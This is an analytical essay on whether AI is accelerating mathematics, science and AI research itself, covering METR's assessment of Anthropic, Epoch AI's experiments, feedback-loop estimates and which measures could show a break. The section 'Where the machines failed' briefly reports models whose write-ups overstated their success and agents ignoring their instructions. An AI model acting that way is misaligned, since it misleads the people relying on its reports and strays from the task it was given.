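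Companies publicise successes and rarely list the problems their models failed to solve, so famous results can exaggerate the general pace of progress. Lists of problems drawn up in advance reduce this bias. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and people settled 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026, METR had found three more that had been fully or partly solved since his last revision. At the old rate, there was about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions in that time, so this count alone was not convincing evidence of a faster pace, though the autumn results are much stronger evidence.

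*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of mathematics. This matters for φ because a machine that answers existing questions but can't pose fruitful new ones will progress quickly only until it runs out of ones it can answer. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company can profit from a better training recipe without knowing why it works. This is plausible for small improvements, but it is less clear that machines can find the next major method this way.

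### Discoveries outside mathematics

METR also looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in other kinds of discovery. Reports of security flaws in software rose sharply. The file-transfer program cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June, and the encryption library OpenSSL went from 6 to 39 by early August. Part of the increase comes from extra effort, because AI companies have paid for large searches. The extra flaws are also less serious on average. Across all software, the number of flaws reported grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by 10%. Attacks can follow months or years later, though.

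Progress in finding faster algorithms did not clearly accelerate. The chess program Stockfish, tested on the same hardware, kept gaining about 50 points a year on the scale used to rate chess players. Programs for complex scheduling problems had improved by 13% in one earlier release and 0.6% in the latest. METR finds this somewhat puzzling because AI tools had set individual records, and suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best methods secret.

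Most of science had not visibly sped up by June 2026. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers posted online and found no increase in the number of results per paper, measured by figures, tables and theorems. Errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022 either. Output per author had grown, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. The fastest growth was in papers about AI.

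### Research speed at Anthropic

The best evidence for the feedback loop comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR carried out without payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use.

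The central measure combines scores on many tests into one index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that AI had probably caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

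METR is confident that faster growth in training compute can't explain the change, although other factors probably helped in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed, because the case for a change depends on unreleased models.

It also depends on trust, because Anthropic was entitled to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes the reasons for the 80% figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

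A doubled slope is acceleration in the strong sense if the index behaves like a logarithm of capability, as such indices are usually assumed to. But one year of faster progress can't show whether the rate will keep rising or has made a single jump to a higher level. Scores on many of the tests are also close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

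In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. She allows for 2 to 3 times.
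2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, λ is ½, and tripling the speed requires nine times the labour. Her range becomes 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so the multiple must keep growing just to hold the new pace. She settles on about 10 times, with great uncertainty.

Anthropic staff informally give a similar estimate of their own speed-up, about 12 times, but such self-reports are weak evidence. Kwa (2026), of METR, derives a much lower minimum from the company's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding tools alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

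If Cotra's calculation is right, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace at which AI improves, because bottlenecks limit the gain. The calculation is usually quoted as a sign of how close an explosion is, and Cotra does write that the speed-up could compound extremely quickly.

### Where the machines failed

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI could invent a training method from scratch. The researchers chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper on it to find something equally good. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after experiments costing thousands of dollars, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from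 50 to 70, for example, 15% of the gain would bring it to 53. The models' write-ups also overstated their success. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique and still did not fully match it.

This test may be too demanding. Human researchers try many ideas, and the ones that work become well-known papers, so a typical researcher with the same budget might not have reached 15% either. The result still shows that the models could not reliably do what the best human teams do, at a time when AI had supposedly doubled one company's progress. Both findings can be true if AI mostly speeds up work that people direct. METR likewise concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

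In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering on two projects, but the original researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and people may be hard on a rival version of their own work. The reviews are more useful for showing what went wrong, including agents ignoring their instructions.

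The failures were on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these fields a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a growing gap between performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. For example, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

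### How strong the loop is

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) grants that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extremely fast progress. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each step takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace.

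We can give a feedback loop a strength of 1 if every 1% improvement in AI leads to another 1% improvement without outside help. Naam's figures imply a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, an outside improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. Feedback of this kind makes progress up to a quarter faster, but it can't keep accelerating progress on its own.

METR's later estimate implies a stronger loop. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. A loop that had settled at that rate would have a strength of about 0.4, at least twice Naam's figure but still well short of 1. This calculation is very rough because the loop has not settled. AI went from helping a little to helping a lot within a year, and the loop's strength may still be rising. On the public evidence, runaway improvement has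 not started. Another year of data from inside the companies would help show whether the loop is strengthening, which should push the multiple well above 2, or whether new tools produced a one-time gain, which should leave it near 2.

### An old trend or a new break

AI is arguably the latest stage of an old trend. Computing power has grown exponentially for most of a century, and today's models would be impossible without that growth. In Kurzweil's theory, a new method takes over whenever an old one levels off, and research by machines could be the next method.

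A hyperbola that began in the nineteenth century would have pushed growth rates up throughout the twentieth, even without AI. The growth rate of American income did not keep rising this way, and productivity growth slowed after 1973 even as computers improved by about 40% a year. The growth of science depended on training and paying more people, which has limits that don't apply to copying software. If growth rates rise after 2025, machines that do research are a new cause, and the rise is better described as a structural break than as a continuation of the earlier trend.

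If anything, AI's success counts slightly against the claim that the singularity began long ago, because a runaway process would have kept accelerating without a new kind of researcher. A single smooth curve fitted to data from 1800 to 2030 might well show acceleration, but only because the last few years pull the whole curve upwards.

Alexander's account allows for a third possibility, in which AI restarts a loop that had run since prehistory and then stopped. The deep past would then be relevant again, but this would not support the claim, because the nineteenth century would be neither the beginning of the acceleration nor a break in it. Alexander thinks Britain's growth stopped fitting the hyperbola after about 1850, when its birth rate began to diverge from its wealth, so for the first industrial country that century would be closer to the end of the loop's original run.

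### Which measures would show a break

Some measures could register a break within a few years, and others can't do so for decades.

| Measure | When a break could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved from a list fixed in advance | 1–2 years | The list runs out |
| Performance of algorithms on fixed hardware | 1–3 years | Companies may keep the best ones secret |
| AI capability indices | 1–3 years | Tests reach their maximum scores |
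| New chemical compounds | 5–10 years | Machines could produce many trivial variants |
| Total factor productivity | 10 years or more | Slow adoption and noisy data |
| Death rates | Decades | Long trials, and few early deaths left to prevent |
| Prizes and histories of science | Decades | Recognition comes late |

Fixed lists of open problems would show a change soonest because people have solved those problems slowly. If people normally settle just under two of Green's problems a year, seven in one year would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. New lists would be even better if mathematicians published them before each generation of models was released and recorded the models' failures as well as their solutions.

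Faster research would take much longer to show up in productivity. Suppose annual TFP growth normally varies by 1.5 percentage points around its average, and AI raises that average from 1% to 2%. It would take about nine years of data for the rise to be twice the margin expected from chance, even if firms adopted AI immediately, which they probably won't. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but the rise in American productivity that Philippon connects with electricity came around 1930. Ordinary productivity figures in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence of whether research had sped up in 2026.

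Prizes are an even slower measure. With current delays, many of the Nobel prizes for work done in 2026 may come after 2046. There is also no Nobel prize for mathematics, the field in which AI has so far made the most difference.
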